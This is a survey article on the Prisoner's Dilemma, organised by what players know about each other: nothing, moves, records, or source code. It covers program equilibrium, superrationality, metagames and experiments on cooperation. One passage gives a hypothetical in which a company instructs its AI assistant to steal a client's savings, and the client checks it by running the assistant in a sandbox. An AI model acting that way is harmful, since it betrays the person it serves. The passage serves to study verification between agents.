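# What players know about each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma: source code, behaviour in the match, behaviour with others, and nothing

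## The Prisoner's Dilemma and four levels of knowledge about the opponent

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. Historians usually credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who tried it on two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners, each deciding whether to confess. Since then, economists, biologists and philosophers have used the game as the standard model of situations in which self-interest prevents a result that everyone would prefer.

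In the textbook version, the players know the rules and the payoffs but nothing about each other. In other versions, a player might be able to look up how the opponent has treated other people, learn what the opponent is about to do, or read the rule the opponent uses to decide. These versions are easiest to state exactly when the players submit computer programs to play for them, because the rules can then specify what information each program receives.

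### The payoffs

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) shows where suitable numbers come from. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one; Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each can keep the cap or give it to the other. Suppose that a player's own cap is worth 1 to that player and the other's cap is worth 3. If both give, each ends up with a cap worth 3. If both keep, each still has a cap worth 1. A player who keeps while the other gives has both caps, worth 4, and the giver has nothing. Subtract the 1 that each started with, and the gains and losses are as follows, with the row player's payoff first:

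| | Other cooperates (C) | Other defects (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (C) | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect (D) | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The table is equivalent to a game in which both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate by paying 1 to give the other player 3. If both pay, each gains 2. If neither pays, both get 0. If only one pays, that player loses 1 and the other gains 3. Each player who cooperates therefore adds 2 to the combined payoff, which is 0, 2 or 4 depending on how many cooperate.

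Biologists call a game of this form a donation game. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* illustrates it with two people who each produce a blood factor that the other lacks. When one gives blood, the donor loses c and the recipient gains b, where b is larger than c, so the four payoffs are b − c, −c, b and 0. The table above has b = 3 and c = 1. The ratio c/b, here 1/3, is the donor's loss as a fraction of the recipient's gain, and it allows comparison of results from tables with different scales.

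Adding the same constant to every payoff does not change the strategic situation, and *Matrix games between full siblings in Mendelian populations* uses this to remove negative payoffs. So the table in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), with entries 3, 0, 4 and 1, is the same game with 1 added to every payoff.

The donation game is only one kind of Prisoner's Dilemma. The general definition requires only that a player's payoff be highest for defecting against a cooperator, followed by mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, and lowest for cooperating with a defector. Game theorists label these payoffs T (temptation), R (reward), P (punishment) and S (sucker), and write T > R > P > S. Osborne (2002), in *Nash Equilibrium*, describes two firms that each set a high or a low price. They earn 1000 each if both prices are high and 600 each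 if both are low. If the prices differ, the firm with the low price earns 1200 and the other loses 200. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating means keeping the price high, which costs a firm 200 if its rival does the same and 800 if its rival sets a low price. In the donation game, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 whatever the opponent does, which keeps the arithmetic simple but hides any effects of such a difference.

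### Best response, dominance and equilibrium

A best response is a choice that gives a player at least as high a payoff as any alternative, given what the other player does. Against a cooperator, defecting gives 3 and cooperating gives 2, so defecting is the best response.

One choice strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. Defection strictly dominates cooperation here because it yields 3 rather than 2 if the opponent cooperates, and 0 rather than −1 if the opponent defects. Defection is also better against an opponent who chooses at random. If the opponent cooperates with probability q, defecting yields 3q on average and cooperating yields 3q − 1, because cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1.

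A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Mutual defection is the only one in this game. A player who switches from mutual defection to cooperation goes from 0 to −1. A player who switches from mutual cooperation to defection goes from 2 to 3, and a lone cooperator who switches to defection goes from −1 to 0.

The definition of equilibrium considers changes by only one player at a time, so mutual defection can be an equilibrium even though each player would gain 2 if both switched to cooperation. Osborne splits the definition into two conditions: each player chooses the best action given a belief about what the others will do, and that belief is correct. A dominant choice is best under any belief, so dominance needs only the first condition. When programs can respond to one another, there is often no dominant choice. The best choice then depends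 on what a player believes about the others, so it matters whether that belief is correct.

### The program game

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagined two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both would rather have two open disks than none, and each would most like to use the other's disk while keeping their own closed. Each submits a program, written in an agreed language, to make the choice for them. A computer runs both programs, each program outputs a move, and the programmers receive the payoffs for that pair of moves. This is a program game, and the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma it is built on is the base game.

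The simplest programs name a move. Tennenholtz wrote them as DO(coop) and DO(defect), and they are now usually called CooperateBot and DefectBot. Richer programs are possible because, as John von Neumann observed, a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In the version where each program reads the other's file, A(B) denotes the move that program A makes when it receives program B's code. The player who submitted A gets the base-game payoff for the pair of moves A(B) and B(A).

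A program that never stops running never makes a move, so the rules must exclude such programs or assign them a move. Tennenholtz uses a language without loops, in which every program halts, while Oesterheld allows for a default move such as defection. Programs often need their own code as well as the opponent's. Most authors supply it, though a programmer can instead write a program that reproduces its own text.

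Each player picks a program and collects the payoff. The program follows its instructions and, unlike the player, has no stake in the outcome. The players submit their programs without having seen each other's, and cannot withdraw them. Only the programs receive information about the opponent, and they receive it when they run.

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one while the other's stays fixed. Suppose two programs both cooperate, earning 2 each, and one player considers submitting DefectBot instead. In the base game, switching to defection would earn 3 because the opponent's move stays fixed, but in the program game only the opponent's program stays fixed, and its move may change if its input does. DefectBot earns 3 if the other program still cooperates and 0 if it defects.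 Which of these happens depends on what the other program can find out about its opponent.

The word "program" can be read broadly, as a rule that is set before the game and actually determines the move. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, use readable programs as a formal model of institutions that can see one another's operating policies, and call the field open-source game theory. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, count company bylaws, constitutions and the weights of an AI model among the things that can serve as programs.

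### Four kinds of input

What a program can do depends on what it receives. At the bottom it receives nothing about the opponent. It may still choose at random, but it cannot treat one opponent differently from another:

```
program DefectBot():
    return D
```

CooperateBot is the same program with C in place of D.

Next, a program might receive a record of the opponent's moves against other players. This is roughly like checking a seller's ratings before buying from them for the first time.

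```
program RecordBot(record):
    if record contains a D:
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

A newcomer with an empty record passes this test, which a more cautious programmer might want to change. A record of moves alone also does not distinguish a player who defected against a cooperator from one who defected against a known cheat. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) models randomly paired players who each observe some of their partner's past actions, but without that context. Some laboratory experiments provide it by also showing what the partner's own partners had done, which economists call second-order information.

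A program might instead receive the opponent's behaviour in the match itself, meaning what the opponent does, or would do, against this very player:

```
program Mirror(opponents_move):
    return opponents_move
```

A program that takes its opponent's move as input needs a source for that input, such as the opponent moving first, earlier rounds, or a reliable prediction. Without one, the input may not exist. If one program copies the opponent's move and the other does the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both. If both programs copy, they could both cooperate or both defect, and the programs don't determine which.

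Last, a program might receive the opponent's source code, with a guarantee that this code is what will run. The guarantee matters as much as the code, since a player could otherwise publish one program and run another. The shortest program to make use of it is CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself:

```
program CliqueBot(opponents_source):
    if opponents_source == my_source:
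        return C
    else:
        return D
```

The crudest way to use an opponent's source code is to compare the texts of the two programs. A program can also run the opponent's code to see what it does, or try to prove a statement about it.

Suppose an opponent has cooperated with ten other players but will defect now, because its code contains a line that singles out this player. DefectBot has no input and always defects. RecordBot receives ten C's and cooperates, which lowers its payoff by 1. Mirror receives a D and defects, but its input doesn't show why the opponent defects. A program with the source code can read both the line that singles it out and the lines that produced the ten C's.

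In principle, an opponent's source code contains everything in the other inputs, because it determines how the opponent treats every player. But a program that gets only the code must work out for itself whether the opponent ever cooperates, which can be hard. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) contrasts program games in this respect with a setting in which players receive facts about each other's behaviour directly. The opponent's record with other players does not contain its behaviour in the match, or vice versa, since it may always cooperate in one and defect in the other.

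Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, classifies strategies in a similar way, by what their decisions depend on: nothing, some trait of the other player's text, the other player's decision towards oneself, or the other player's treatment of third parties. Players in this game submit their strategies as descriptions in ordinary language, which an AI model interprets. Every player can read the other's whole text, but a strategy may use much less information than it receives.

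### Knowing the game and knowing the player

Even when a program gets no input about its opponent, its author knows the rules and the payoff table and can build that knowledge into it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) distinguishes uncertainty about the structure of a game (who is playing, what they can do, what they stand to gain) from strategic uncertainty, which is about what the other players will do. The four kinds of input all concern strategic uncertainty.

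Players can have long experience of a game without knowing anything about their current opponent. Osborne imagines a large population for each role, with new opponents drawn at random each time, much as buyers meet sellers they will never deal with again. The players learn how a typical opponent behaves but nothing about the particular one they face, so they cannot treat that opponent differently from the rest.

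*RevengeBench* (2026) almost completely separates knowledge of the game from knowledge of the opponent. Each challenger writes code to beat a fixed program, and all challengers receive the same description of the game. One group gets nothing more, a second also gets a reconstruction of the opponent's code based on its behaviour, and a third gets the real code. The separation is imperfect because challengers see the results after each round and may revise their programs, so even the group without any code can learn something about the opponent from play.

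### Seeing the opponent and being visible to it

Sometimes only one player can learn about the other. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, give the example of Alice, who has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting a company's AI assistant manage it. Honest management would earn $50,000, which Alice and the company would split evenly, but the company might have instructed the assistant to steal the full $150,000. The company then shares part of the assistant's source code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the assistant in a sandbox and find out what it will do. The assistant cannot tell whether she has done this, or cannot act on it, and the company gets no comparable information about Alice.

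Duclaux and colleagues allow for this in their definitions. They specify, separately for each player, what that player's program receives as input when the opponent submits a given program. The input can range from being the same whatever the opponent submits, which reveals nothing, to identifying the opponent's program exactly. The two players can be at different points on this scale.

The direction matters because, in the payoff table, a player's own move changes that player's payoff by 1, while the opponent's move changes it by 3. Seeing the opponent helps a program choose its own move. If the program is visible to the opponent, the player's choice of program may also influence the opponent's move, which has the larger effect on the player's payoff. The player may not want this influence. The company in the example might prefer that Alice never looked. There is also no influence if the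 opponent's program ignores what it receives, as DefectBot does when it makes the same move whatever source code it is given.

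## No knowledge: why defection is the classical answer, from 1950

### The experiment at RAND

Flood and Dresher designed their game in January 1950 as a hard test of the idea that players end up at a Nash equilibrium. They picked payoffs under which equilibrium play would earn much less than cooperation. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) gives the figures. In each round, mutual cooperation paid one player half a cent and the other a full cent, while mutual defection paid them nothing and half a cent respectively. Over 100 rounds, a pair who always defected would have earned 50 cents between them, and a pair who always cooperated $1.50. The two colleagues who played earned $1.05, 40 cents for one and 65 for the other.

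Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the equilibrium prediction, and Flood proposed in *Some Experimental Games* (1958) that people tend to "split the difference" instead. According to Roth, Nash objected that 100 rounds between the same two people amount to one long game, in which each player can react to what the other has done. He suggested rotating the players and not telling anyone what the others had chosen until all the trials were over. In that version, players know the payoffs but learn nothing about their current opponent, and the theoretical answer is clearly to defect.

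### Why guesses about the opponent do not matter

If the opponent cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 3q − 1 on average and defecting earns 3q, so defecting gains exactly 1 whatever q is. If a player learns that q is 0.9 rather than 0.1, the expected payoff of defecting rises from 0.3 to 2.7, but defecting is still the better choice. Information helps a player only if it might change the player's decision, so in this game even a perfect forecast of the opponent's move is worth nothing, provided that the opponent does not know about the forecast.

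In other Prisoner's Dilemmas the gain from defecting can vary with q, but it is always positive. With the general payoffs it is q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S), a weighted average of two positive numbers. For Osborne's two firms, cutting the price gains 200 if the rival's price is high and 800 if it is low, so the expected gain is 800 − 600q. The low price is therefore better for a firm whatever q is, although q still affects how much profit it can expect.

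The argument for defection requires each player to know only their own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. It holds even if the opponent is irrational or chooses by tossing a coin.

### Programs without input

The same conclusion holds when the players submit programs that learn nothing about each other. Program A receives the same input whatever program the opponent submits, so however complex A is, it makes the same move, a, against every opponent. Program B likewise always makes some move, b. The players therefore receive the base-game payoffs for (a, b).

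Suppose a is C. If the first player had submitted DefectBot instead, B would have received the same input and still played b, so the first player would have earned exactly 1 more. So no pair in which either program cooperates is an equilibrium. Now suppose both programs defect. Whatever the first player submits instead, B still defects, and the replacement earns 0 or −1, which is no improvement on 0. The equilibria are therefore exactly the pairs in which both programs defect, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome, as in the base game.

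The proof carries over to other games. If every move has a program that simply plays it, then in equilibrium uninformed programs can reach a pair of moves only if that pair is a Nash equilibrium of the base game. Duclaux and colleagues derive this as the extreme case of a more general theorem about program changes that the opponent cannot detect.

Randomness does not help either. A program that cooperates with probability p earns 3q − p on average against one that cooperates with probability q, so its player would gain p by submitting DefectBot instead. A coin toss that both programs can see does not change this. If the players agreed to cooperate on heads, each would still earn 1 more when the coin came up heads by submitting a program that defects.

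Two players might both submit CooperateBot and earn 2 each. But neither program can check that the other is the same, and CooperateBot would cooperate even with DefectBot. CliqueBot is meant to prevent this, but it needs the opponent's code. Given a blank file, it finds no match and defects.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when programs learn about each other. DefectBot ignores its input and always defects, so the best reply to it is to defect. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if two moves form an equilibrium of the base game, the two programs that always make those moves form a program equilibrium under any amount of information. More knowledge may add cooperative equilibria, but the players still have to avoid mutual defection.

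### What "complete information" covers

Textbooks describe the Prisoner's Dilemma as a game of complete information, a term that covers only the structure of the game. The players know the rules, the available moves and everyone's payoffs, and they know that the others know these things too. In an online debate, *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, one participant took complete information to mean that nothing is hidden, including how the opponent decides. Another went through standard definitions and found that they mention only rules and payoffs. Several sources also count chess as a game of complete information, although chess players do not tell their opponents what they are planning.

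Game theorists usually also assume that rationality is common knowledge, meaning that each player is rational, each knows that the other is, each knows that the other knows, and so on. A player can then predict that the opponent will defect, because a rational player does not choose a dominated move, so q is 0. This prediction does not change the player's own choice, since defecting gains 1 at every value of q.

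Common knowledge can matter in games that closely resemble the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it may make cooperation less likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant in which only one player has a dominant move. Bill and Rose are deciding whether to give each other their caps. Rose would feel so bad about keeping her cap while Bill gave his away that this outcome is worth 1 to her instead of 3. She therefore prefers to cooperate if Bill cooperates (2 against 1) and to defect if he defects (0 against −1). If she knows nothing about Bill, she might well cooperate. But if she knows that he has the usual payoffs and is rational, she can work out that he will defect, so she defects too.

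The answer can change if the opponent's move depends on the player's own. Let x be the chance that the opponent cooperates if the player cooperates, and y the chance that the opponent cooperates if the player defects. Cooperating earns 3x − 1 and defecting earns 3y, so cooperating is better whenever x − y is greater than 1/3, the cost-to-benefit ratio. The dominance argument applies when x and y are equal. Knowing the payoffs and that the opponent is rational may help a player estimate x and y, but it doesn't obviously give any reason to think that they differ.

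### The argument from symmetry

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who worked on conflict and cooperation, argued in his 1966 book *Two-Person Game Theory* that a rational player should cooperate. Since the players are equally rational and their positions are identical, he reasoned, whatever is rational for one must be rational for the other, so they will make the same move. That leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players prefer mutual cooperation.

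The argument also works for players who randomize. A player who cooperates with probability p, against an opponent who cooperates with probability q, earns 3q − p on average. If the opponent is bound to use the same probability, this becomes 2p, which is highest when p = 1.

Hofstadter made the best-known case for this view in a 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He called players superrational if they are rational, rely on each other to be rational, and take this mutual reliance into account when they reason. It is enough that the question "cooperate or defect?" has a correct answer that all of them can find by reasoning, even if they are not copies of each other.

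Hofstadter knew that this sounded like magic, as though choosing C could make distant people choose C. He compared it to two schoolchildren in different parts of the country who each divide 507 by 13. Neither influences the other, but a girl who works out that the answer is 39 can be confident that the boy has 39 as well. If the other children's answers were in sealed envelopes on her desk, and she first got 49 and then corrected it to 39, she would change her opinion of what the envelopes contain without changing their contents. In the same way, Hofstadter argued, a player should expect the other players' envelopes to contain whichever choice, C or D, the player's own reasoning leads to.

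If I have a good reason to defect, equally rational players have it too, so I can't count on outwitting them by defecting while they cooperate. This is the strongest part of Hofstadter's case, because the defector has to explain why an argument that is valid for one player wouldn't persuade the others.

Hofstadter tried the idea out on twenty friends, each of whom sent in one letter, C or D, as their move against all nineteen others. Two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while a lone defector got $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each player would have earned $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who studied cooperation in repeated games, defected without hesitation. Hofstadter thought some of the cooperators had the wrong reasons.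 One did not want an international journal to record him as a defector, and another had flipped a coin.

Hofstadter wished afterwards that his letter had stressed how rational the recipients were. But his argument can hold even if only some players are superrational. If a share s of possible opponents reason just as the player does and will make the same move, while the rest cooperate at some fixed rate whatever the player does, then x − y equals s. With the payoffs used here, cooperating is better if s is above 1/3. Among Hofstadter's friends, s seems to have been close to zero.

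### Replies to the symmetry argument

Symmetry rules out the two outcomes in which the players make different moves, but it doesn't rule out mutual defection. Two players who both follow the dominance argument also make the same move, for the same reason, and get 0 each. If dominance is the correct reasoning, Hofstadter's schoolchildren will all write down D. Rapoport and Hofstadter need the further step that a player may compare the two symmetric outcomes and pick the better one. The dispute is over this step, because a single player controls only one of the two moves.

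Sidney Nagel, one of the twenty friends, told Hofstadter that he had lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate but could not find a justification for it. He reasoned that his choice would not affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat the others' choices as fixed, and then defecting was best. Hofstadter agreed that someone who regards the choices as independent should defect, but denied that rational players could regard them that way.

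Two rational players may also be less alike than the argument requires. In *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a critic asked the proponent to imagine writing a rational program that cooperates with other rational programs. The critic would then copy it and add one line that makes the copy defect against the original. The two programs would otherwise behave identically, but when they met, the copy would earn 3 and the original −1. If the original is rational, it is hard to say what makes the copy irrational.

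The proponent answered that the original would notice the extra line and defect, because each player has access to a full description of the other. The critic largely accepted that assumption. But it gives both players source access, so the original can read the extra line and punish the altered copy for it. The risk of that punishment is a different reason to cooperate from the one Rapoport and Hofstadter gave. Without access to the code, the original cannot tell the altered copy from an exact one.

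### The evidential answer

Evidential decision theorists reply that a player should judge each move by the outcome they would expect if they learned they had made it. On this view x and y are ordinary conditional probabilities, and they can differ even if neither player influences the other. The clearest case is an opponent who is an exact replica of the player, so that x is 1 and y is 0. Cooperating then earns 2 and defecting earns 0.

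The players need not be exactly alike for cooperating to earn more. If the opponent makes the same move as the player 80% of the time, whichever move that is, cooperating earns 1.4 on average and defecting 0.6. The two averages are equal when the moves match two times out of three.

Causal decision theorists accept these probabilities but deny that they should guide the choice, because the player cannot affect whether the replica cooperates. They therefore use the same number, q, for both x and y, and defecting gains 1 again. Most players who reason this way will meet a replica who reasons the same way, and will end up with 0. Causal decision theorists regard this as bad luck in the situation, not a mistake in the choice.

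The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Taking both gets you a thousand dollars more whatever the closed box holds, but people who take only the closed box usually leave richer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that two players who each fill the other's closed box by cooperating are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If a filled closed box holds 3 and the open box holds 1, every payoff is 1 higher than in the table used here.

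How much correlation an evidential decision theorist needs depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs used here, x − y must exceed 1/3. In Newcomb's original version it need only exceed 1/1000, so a predictor who is right 51% of the time is accurate enough. For most pairs of strangers in a Prisoner's Dilemma, x − y would probably be between these two values, but it is not clear how anyone would measure it.

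Program equilibrium is defined causally, by what a player would gain from submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same. Two evidential decision theorists who considered themselves sufficiently alike might both submit CooperateBot and be pleased with the result, but the pair would still not be an equilibrium. They would also have some knowledge of each other, since the belief that an opponent thinks as you do is a belief about that opponent, or at least about the population the opponent comes from.

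### How often people cooperate

In experiments, about half of people cooperate with an anonymous stranger in a game played once, though nobody would if people cared only about their own payoffs and followed the dominance argument. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,609 people recruited through the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each played a single game, drawn at random from eight with different payoffs. Between 47% and 64% cooperated, depending on the game.

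The researchers also had 162 students at the University of Nottingham play all eight games. As Nash had suggested in 1950, the students heard nothing about anyone else's choices until the end. They cooperated less, at rates between 28% and 49%. A quarter of them defected in every game, 8% cooperated in every game, and the other two thirds cooperated in some games and defected in others.

None of the eight games has quite the same proportions as the payoff table used here, in which defecting always gains half as much as the players gain by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. In the two closest games, 61% and 64% of the online participants cooperated, as did 49% and 45% of the students.

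Gächter and colleagues found more cooperation, both among students and online, when mutual cooperation paid much more than mutual defection. The exact payoffs should not matter to players who care only about money, since defecting earns more in all eight games. The evidence on other features of the payoffs is less consistent. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) combined 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants and found that the risk of cooperating alone best explained differences in cooperation between one-shot games. Gächter and colleagues re-analysed only the 36 games that were strict Prisoner's Dilemmas in which mutual cooperation gave the highest combined payoff, and found that the effect of risk was small and no longer statistically significant. That could partly be because they had only half as many games left.

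The researchers also asked participants how likely they thought the other person was to cooperate. In the single-game study, people whose estimate was ten percentage points higher were about six points more likely to cooperate themselves. According to the dominance calculation, q should have had no effect.

The calculation still holds for players who want only what is in the payoff table. The experimenters controlled how much money people received, but not what they cared about. Someone who values a stranger's dollar at more than a third of their own will pay 1 to give the stranger 3, whatever the stranger does. For that person cooperation is the dominant move, and the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. Other people may be more like Rose, who feels bad only about cheating a cooperator. With her payoffs, cooperating earns 3q − 1 and defecting earns q, where q is the chance that Bill cooperates.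 She should cooperate if she thinks q is above one half, so a better estimate of q can help her choose.

The influence may also run the other way, with people who are inclined to cooperate inferring from this that others will. The political scientist John Orbell and the psychologist Robyn Dawes found evidence for such reasoning in experiments where people could decline to play. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they concluded that people who expected cooperation were relying on their own tendencies rather than on any skill at reading their opponents. But someone who infers other people's choices from their own may still defect. Scott Buresh, another of the friends who answered Hofstadter's letter, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time and guessed that about a third of the others would cooperate (the true figure was 30%). He calculated that with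 six or seven cooperators he would earn about three times as much by defecting, so he defected.

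## Knowing the opponent's move, policy or disposition: 1960s to 1980s

### Moving second

Buresh had to guess how many of the others would cooperate, but a player who moves second can see what the opponent has done. If player 1 moves first, player 2 still gets exactly 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whichever move player 1 made.

Player 1 can predict that player 2 will defect in any case. Player 1 therefore gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, and so defects. Both players get 0, as they do when they move at the same time. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction because it starts from the last decision and works back to the first.

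The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the same reasoning in the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who imagined two neighbours whose corn ripens on different days and who need each other's help to harvest it. The farmer whose corn ripens tomorrow won't help today, because he expects no help in return once his neighbour's corn is in, and both lose their harvests. A buyer who has paid for a used car but hasn't yet received the title is a first mover who has cooperated.

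In some similar games, seeing the first move is enough. Rose would feel bad about keeping her cap if Bill gave his away. When they chose at the same time, she defected only because she expected Bill to defect. If Bill goes first and knows how she feels, he gives her his cap, because she will then give him hers and he gets 2 instead of 0. But if he thinks she cares only about caps, he keeps his, and she keeps hers, so Bill needs to know how Rose would respond to each of his moves.

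### Four policies for the second mover

A complete plan for player 2 has to cover both of player 1's possible moves, so there are four: always cooperate, always defect, copy player 1's move, or do the opposite. The payoffs are as follows, with player 1's first:

| Player 1's move | Always C | Always D | Copy | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| D | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |

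Player 1 no longer has a dominant move, because cooperating is better against copy and defecting is better against the other three policies. But there is still only one equilibrium, in which player 1 defects and player 2 chooses always D. If player 1 cooperates, player 2's best policies are always D and opposite, which both earn 3, but player 1 would rather defect against either of them. If player 1 defects, player 2's best policies are always D and copy, which both earn 0, but against copy player 1 would switch to cooperating and get 2.

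The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that even if the players don't know in advance who will go first, the only equilibrium is still for both to defect in both positions. Suppose each submits an opening move and a policy for replying, and a coin toss decides the order. If both submit "open with C, otherwise copy", both get 2. But a player who replaces "copy" with "always D" still gets 2 when going first and gets 3 when going second, or 2.5 on average.

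Player 2 benefits if player 1 expects player 2 to copy player 1's move, because player 1 will then cooperate. But once player 1 has cooperated, player 2 earns more by defecting than by copying. To profit from a policy of copying, player 2 must let player 1 see the policy and be unable to abandon it afterwards.

### Howard's metagames

The game theorist Nigel Howard studied such policies systematically in *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971). He used the word "metagame" for a game in which a player chooses a policy for responding to the other player's choice. The table above shows the simplest case. Howard then let player 1 respond to player 2's policy.

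Player 1 now chooses a list of four moves, one for each policy that player 2 might have. With two possible moves in each place, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 lists. Michael Taylor, in *The Possibility of Cooperation*, prints the payoffs for all sixteen. Four of them are enough to show how the game works:

| Player 1's response | Always C | Always D | Copy | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C only against copy | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 3, −1 |
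| C against copy and always C | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 3, −1 |
| D against everything | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |
| C against everything | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |

Suppose player 2's policy is to copy player 1's move, and player 1 cooperates only if it sees that policy. Then player 1 cooperates, player 2 does the same, and both get 2.

Player 2 cannot gain by changing policy. If player 2 switches to always C, player 1 defects and player 2 gets −1. If player 2 switches to always D, both defect and player 2 gets 0. If player 2 switches to the opposite policy, player 1 defects, and player 2 then has to cooperate and gets −1.

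Player 1 cannot gain either. As long as player 2 copies, only the "copy" entry on player 1's list matters. If player 1 changes it to D, player 2 defects as well and player 1 gets 0 instead of 2. The pair is therefore an equilibrium, and it produces mutual cooperation.

Another reason to expect this outcome is that cooperating only against copy gives player 1 the highest available payoff against each of the four policies: 3 against always C, 0 against always D, 2 against copy and 3 against opposite. Player 1 therefore has no reason to choose another list. If player 2 expects player 1 to choose this one, player 2's only best choice is copy.

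The game has two other equilibria. In one, player 1 also cooperates against always C, which doesn't change the outcome as long as player 2 copies. In the other, player 1 defects against every policy and player 2 always defects. Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so they would not expect this last equilibrium to occur if they were really playing this game.

Player 2 could next choose a response to each of player 1's sixteen lists, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible policies. According to Taylor, Howard showed that this and all higher levels add no new outcomes. Howard thought that real people reason this way. Rapoport, who had argued for cooperation from symmetry, declared in an enthusiastic article that the theory had resolved the paradox of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

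### The missing procedure

Taylor was not persuaded, because in a game played once without binding agreements, the players choose independently and neither knows what the other has chosen. However much they think about policies and responses to policies, each must pick C or D. In Howard's equilibrium, each player's move depends on the other's policy, but Howard describes no physical procedure that would connect the move to the policy.

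A referee could bind player 2 to a policy. Player 2 would give the referee a written policy, and the referee would show it to player 1, wait for player 1's move and then make the move that the policy requires. Player 2 would write "copy", player 1 would cooperate, and the referee would cooperate on player 2's behalf. But this is a different game, in which one player commits to a policy and the other moves after seeing it. If player 2 could withdraw the policy after seeing player 1 cooperate, player 2 would gain 1 by defecting, and the players would again be in the position of Hume's farmers.

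Taylor objects that a referee of this kind amounts to letting one player choose after the other. Announcing a policy or bargaining would change nothing unless the players were bound by what they said. If they could enforce agreements, they could agree to cooperate and would not need metagames. Taylor also finds Howard inconsistent about what the policies represent. Sometimes they seem to stand for actual bargaining, and sometimes the players only behave as if they had seen each other's choices.

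The players also need different roles, with one copying and the other responding to the policy of copying. If both try to copy, nothing determines whether they cooperate or defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how the players would decide which level of the game they are playing and who gets which role, and why either should expect the other to carry out a visible intention when ignoring it would bring a higher payoff.

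Robinson (1975), in *Critique and comment. Prisoner's Dilemma*, also denied that metagames solve the paradox. Nigel Howard (1976), in *Prisoner's Dilemma*, called his solution descriptive, not normative. Read this way, the theory might explain why some people cooperate without showing that they have good reason to. It would then need evidence that cooperators think about policies, which the equilibrium calculation doesn't provide.

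In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), J. V. Howard (a different Howard) pointed out that when computer programs can read each other's source code, one that is fast enough to work out its opponent's move in advance can carry out the copy policy.

### Gauthier's visible dispositions

The philosopher David Gauthier wanted to show that people who care only about their own interests still have reason to be moral. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that they should choose a disposition, a settled way of dealing with everyone they meet, rather than decide each case separately.

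Gauthier compared two dispositions. Straightforward maximizers always make the move that earns them the most given what they expect others to do, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma they defect. Constrained maximizers cooperate with people they expect to cooperate and defect against the rest. The two can be hard to tell apart in a long series of games, because a straightforward maximizer may also cooperate for a while to keep the other player cooperating. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so the straightforward maximizer defects, but the constrained maximizer still cooperates if the other player is a constrained maximizer too.

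How well each disposition does depends on how visible it is. If people are transparent, everyone can see everyone else's disposition. Two conditional cooperators then earn 2 each, while a defector earns 0 with everybody because conditional cooperators refuse to cooperate with defectors. If people are opaque, nobody can tell the dispositions apart. A defector then gets as much cooperation as anyone else and gains 1 in every game. Gauthier thought that real people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but sometimes get them wrong.

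Jordan Howard Sobel's *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* describes how Gauthier set two arguments about transparent people against each other. One is the dominance argument applied to dispositions. If others cooperate with probability q, a straightforward maximizer who can predict them earns 3 whenever they cooperate, or 3q on average, while a constrained maximizer earns 2q. Gauthier rejected this argument because it uses the same q for both. Transparent people cooperate with constrained maximizers and not with straightforward ones, so q is higher for a constrained maximizer.

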